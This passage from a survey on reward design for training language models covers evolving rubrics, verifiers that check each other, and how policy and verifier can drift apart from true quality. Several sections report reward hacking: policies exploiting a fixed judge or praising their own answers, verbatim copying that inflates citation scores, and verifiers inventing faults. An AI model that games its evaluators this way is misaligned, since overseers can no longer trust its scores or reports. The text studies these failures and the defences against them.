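| Same, with new criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Same, with new criteria from comparisons with the original policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
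| Same, with new criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

New criteria from comparisons improved all three results more than criteria from single responses did. But much of the gain on AlpacaEval seems to come from longer answers. With the previous step as the control, the win rate was 8.6 points higher than with human-written rubrics alone, but only 2.4 points higher after correcting for length. Human-written rubrics alone raised the uncorrected win rate by 16.4 points but barely changed the corrected one.

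Comparisons can also miss an exploit that both policies share. If the policy has praised its own answers for hundreds of steps, the policy from the previous step will do the same, and o3-mini will find no difference to describe. Comparing with the original policy avoids this problem, although the two comparisons performed about equally well here.

#### Rubrics that draw on search results

A rubric writer can also use information that the policy lacked when it wrote its answer. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to search the web and write long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes a permanent set of criteria from the results. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's responses to a question, along with the documents found, and writes further criteria. Some reward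 useful information that only a few responses include. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look more accurate.

The list of criteria would otherwise keep growing, so the system scores all the responses on each added criterion. It drops any criterion on which every response scores the same, since that criterion can't affect a GRPO update, and keeps those whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

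This rule keeps the rubric informative but doesn't test whether a criterion is valid. If one response in eight fails a criterion, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.33. If the judge can't tell whether responses meet a criterion and passes half of them at random, the standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible, so the rule would keep the meaningless criterion ahead of the useful one. The rule also drops a criterion that has stopped a bad habit, because every response now passes it, and the rubric writer has to notice if the habit returns.

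Reinforcement learning with the full system raised the policy's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Evolving rubrics explain only a small part of this gain, because in a separate comparison, training with just the permanent criteria scored at most 2 points lower. The gap widened during training, as one would expect if fixed criteria gradually become out of date.

The source of the permanent criteria also mattered. In shorter, 500-step runs with fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on search results, to 55.6 with criteria written without searching, and only to 54.8 with one general rubric for every question.

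Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT-4.1 and the smaller model that judged the responses with the original Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model. After 1,000 steps, the policy had gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. An evolving rubric can therefore help even when the model that writes it is no stronger than the policy.

#### Training the rubric writer

Several methods from 2026 also train the model that writes the rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that a fixed rubric can be too strict early in training, when every response gets a similarly low score, and that updating it once per pass through the data is too slow. It trains the rubric writer and the policy against each other within every step, so the criteria become more detailed as the policy improves. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the rubric writer and the policy, 50 steps at a time. Qin and colleagues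 list two related methods, DynamicRubric and ARCO, that also adapt the rubric or the evaluator while the policy learns.

*EvoRubric* (2026) trains a single model to write both responses and new criteria. It keeps a permanent base rubric and stores the selected new criteria for later steps. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compares its method, RACE, with alternatives including EvoLM and several kinds of fixed rubric. RACE had the highest average score across eight benchmarks, 73.0. Such averages show that the policies improved, but they don't measure how much gaming the updated rubrics prevented.

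### Training a verifier to find faults

A verifier can also learn from attempts to deceive it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a verifier against "provers", models that write solutions to school mathematics problems. Some solutions were meant to be correct and others wrong but convincing, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. Bukharin and colleagues point out that this method works only for tasks where a rule-based check can determine whether a solution is correct.

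A written proof is harder to check than a final answer, because it can reach a true conclusion through a false step. A verifier can read the proof, list its faults and give it a score. If experts have scored some proofs, developers can reward the verifier for giving the same scores.

However, a verifier rewarded only for matching experts' scores could learn to invent faults. Suppose a proof has a gap in step 7, and experts give it 0. One verifier report identifies the gap, while another wrongly claims that step 3 is faulty, and both give the proof 0. Both earn full reward, so training reinforces the invented fault as strongly as the real one. If 80% of the training proofs are flawed, a verifier that always claims a serious fault will reach the right verdict 80% of the time, but its reports would be useless to a policy trying to correct a proof.

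DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs that DeepSeek released in November 2025, addresses this with a second verifier, which checks whether the reported faults are real. In the example, the second verifier would reject the claim about step 3, and the report would lose reward. Checking one claimed fault should be easier than searching a whole proof, because the report gives the location and the reason.

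The first verifier could respond by reporting only one obvious fault and ignoring the rest, since every fault it reports would then be real. The reward for matching the experts' score limits this, because missing a serious fault usually leads to a wrong score. But the second verifier is also a learned model, so if it accepts a certain kind of false criticism, the first verifier can learn to produce it, just as a policy learns to exploit its judge.

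### When policy and verifier drift together

The main objection to updating the verifier is that the policy and verifier may come to agree with each other while both move away from true quality. This would look like success, because the policy would score high and the verifier would flag few errors. The risk is greatest when the models themselves generate the new training signal.

Majority voting is the simplest example. The policy answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the answer key, and every response that matches it earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one experiment, 37% of these answer keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Rewards can be correct even when the answer key is wrong because wrong answers tend to differ. If two of eight responses give the same wrong answer and the other six give six different wrong answers, the answer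 key is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are correctly zero.

Training then makes the common answer more frequent. If six of the eight responses now give it, the average reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.75, while the share of correct rewards has fallen from 75% to 25%. In a real run, the accuracy of the rewards similarly fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps as the average reward kept rising. In another run, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

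Self-generated rewards can still help for a while. Training on a small set of questions raised one model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9 to 40.2, although the model may have seen the problems before. With larger training sets, every self-generated reward in one study eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Models can also lose abilities without a drop in average accuracy. Across three models in another study, accuracy on single attempts stayed level or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

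Updating the source of the reward may only delay collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe rewarding a model for self-certainty, its confidence in its own output. A policy exploited a fixed copy of the scoring model after about 100 steps. When the scoring model changed along with the policy, training stayed stable throughout the 150-step test, but longer runs elsewhere with the same kind of reward collapsed. Yue and Vance had more success by building the answer key from the untrained model's votes and keeping it fixed, so it couldn't change with the policy.

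#### Occasional outside checks

A small amount of outside information can prevent much of this damage. The survey describes three examples.

- One system rewarded the majority answer only if the proof checker Lean could confirm it. On average across nine benchmarks, this worked about as well as training with real answer keys, with scores of 35.40 and 35.56 for one model.
- Another bought correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the system chose the problems where labels would help most, but not when it chose them at random.
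- A third used a tool to check answers, although only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were right. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers that the tool rejected made the results worse.

The last result suggests that even a poor check can help if its errors differ from the policy's. Methods that only stabilise the vote, without outside information, can't correct an answer the policy consistently gets wrong.

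The methods that update rubrics differ in how much outside information they use. *EvoLM* describes two earlier methods: RLCER, which needs correct final answers, and Rubric-ARM, which needs preference labels. *EvoLM* needs neither, and *EvoRubrics* claims that the contest between policy and evaluator can provide a useful signal without outside supervision. Both can therefore be used on tasks without labels, but they are more exposed to shared drift.

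One way to detect reward hacking is to test the policy on criteria kept out of training. Rezaei and colleagues tested their policies on new prompts, using human-written rubrics that contained none of the criteria added during training. On general questions, the average score was 61.0 after training with fixed rubrics and 63.2 after training with the best updated ones, so the new criteria had not pulled the policy away from what the annotators asked for. The test can't detect a decline in qualities that the annotators also left out, such as brevity.
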